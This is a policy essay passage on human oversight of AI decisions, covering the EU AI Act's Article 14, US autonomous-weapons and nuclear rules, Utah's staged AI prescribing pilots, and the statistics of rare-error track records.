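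Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this and still want to keep it. They can argue that a reviewer with enough time, the right information and the authority to refuse is a different kind of safeguard from one who just clicks "approve". An agency can test which kind it has by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they catch few, the agency should stop presenting the review as a protection.

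Removing the reviewer does not solve the problem of blame either, since a company can still blame the customer for misusing its product. Green does not propose leaving algorithms unsupervised. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, give evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

The evidence on doctors and other reviewers mostly supports Green's view of case-by-case review. His proposal would also help address the claims about aims and responsibility, because it makes officials defend both the system's purpose and their decision to use it. But an agency can't foresee every failure before it adopts a system, so someone still needs the power to stop the system afterwards.

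### The rules at the end of 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Many uses of AI in hiring, credit, policing and border control count as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

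Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union had planned to apply it to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in May the Parliament and the Council adopted an amendment that postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU delayed it partly because the technical standards were not ready, and only one had appeared by October. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the oversight duties for the listed uses have not changed.

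The article addresses several of Green's complaints, particularly by mentioning automation bias. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could meet the article's design requirements and still have reviewers who miss almost every error.

US policy on autonomous weapons is less specific. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each target. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

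In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill required that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. Operators would also have to receive adequate monitoring data. The system would have to record how it selected targets, and the military would have to log failures and near misses. These provisions would give operators some of the real control that Elish's pilots lack, and would help investigators tell who was at fault. But this was only a committee draft, and it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The testing office that would have to check the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

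The administration has been pressing for faster military adoption of AI. Weaver reported on a presidential order in June (*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Guidance followed exactly two months later (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

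Governments agree most readily on human control when it concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement is a political commitment with no means of verification. The Senate committee's draft would put a similar limit into US law by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association points out that the draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting.

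That omission matters because a president could make the final decision and still depend on AI for the warning, the list of targets and the estimate of how much time is left to respond. Petrov could question his system because he had ground radar to compare it with. A rule about who gives the order protects against a false alarm only if that person also has some independent evidence.

### Utah's staged review

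Utah takes a more gradual approach, in which doctors review less of an AI's work as its record grows. Nolla Health launched its acne pilot on 5 October 2026 under a state program that can waive some rules for companies that want to test AI services. A patient answers questions and scans their face with a phone, and the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

Two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then issues prescriptions directly for up to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a person. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives these details from Nolla's own description. The first stage lasts at least four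 weeks and the second at least eight, so the third can't begin before 28 December.

To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A separate pilot by the company Legion, which only renews existing psychiatric prescriptions, requires higher agreement rates. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they check in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they check afterwards.

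Doctors can reasonably choose different creams for the same acne, so some disagreements are not errors. This makes the looser target for the AI with more freedom less odd than it may seem. The seriousness of the disagreements matters more. Five trivial ones in 100 cases would be fine, but one dangerous prescription could pass the same test if the patient happened to suffer no harm.

Agreement rates also depend on how a company counts them. The first Utah pilot, run by Doctronic since January 2026, renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Over the first five months, the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When that doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved.

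Only the higher figure, 97%, would pass Nolla's 95% test. It overstates safety, because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned. A second doctor who also checked the other 91% would probably have objected to a few of them. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend this pilot in April. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board argued that renewing a prescription requires a doctor to reassess the patient and look for side effects. The state stressed in its reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), that a doctor still approved every renewal. That answers the objection only for the first stage, because all these pilots are meant to reduce such approvals. Vaidya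 (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that three pilots approved in October could eventually lead to care without human review.

### How long a record rare errors require

If a serious harm has probability p for each patient, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. It is close to 3/n:

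| Patients without a serious harm | Highest rate of harm still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 |
| 500 | 1 in 167 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of treating 500 patients without seriously harming any of them. If 20,000 people then used it, it would seriously harm about 20. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests can reveal bad recommendations, but not how patients would have reacted to the treatment.

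Human doctors begin prescribing without a record of 30,000 patients, but Penn LDI points out that they first need years of education, supervised training, standardised tests and a licence. Those requirements work because people who understand the hard cases in an exam usually understand easier ones too. The same isn't true of KataGo, so passing a test is weaker evidence about an AI. Slides from the State of Utah list a "digital residency" and monitored clinical trials among the possible ways to license an AI. Trials with thousands of patients would be better at detecting rare errors than a short residency.

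The record needed also depends on how much harm an error can do before someone notices. Moving from approval in advance to weekly review is easy to justify if a week of the wrong cream does little damage. The state would then mainly need to know that doctors were really checking the AI's prescriptions before approving them in the first stage. It could have doctors write their own prescription before seeing the AI's, and mix in some deliberately wrong prescriptions to see whether they object.

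The move to a monthly sample is harder to justify. With a 10% sample, ten bad prescriptions occur on average for every one that a doctor sees. Patients will report a painful rash, prompting a doctor's review, but they may not realise that the AI has mistaken another skin condition for acne. Random sampling finds such errors slowly. Doctors could look more closely at cases unlike those the AI was trained on, and outside testers could try to make it fail. Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's pilot, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

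For other decisions the necessary record is much longer. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet of driverless cars would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A large company can eventually drive that far. Nobody can build a comparable record for nuclear launch decisions, which is a strong reason to leave those decisions to humans however well an AI performs in simulations.

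A track record also applies only to the system and patients that produced it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Nolla's adviser hopes to offer the acne service to patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. The trust earned with the first 500 adults should not carry over to a new model, younger patients or a different kind of drug, so in each case the doctors should go back to approving every prescription in advance.
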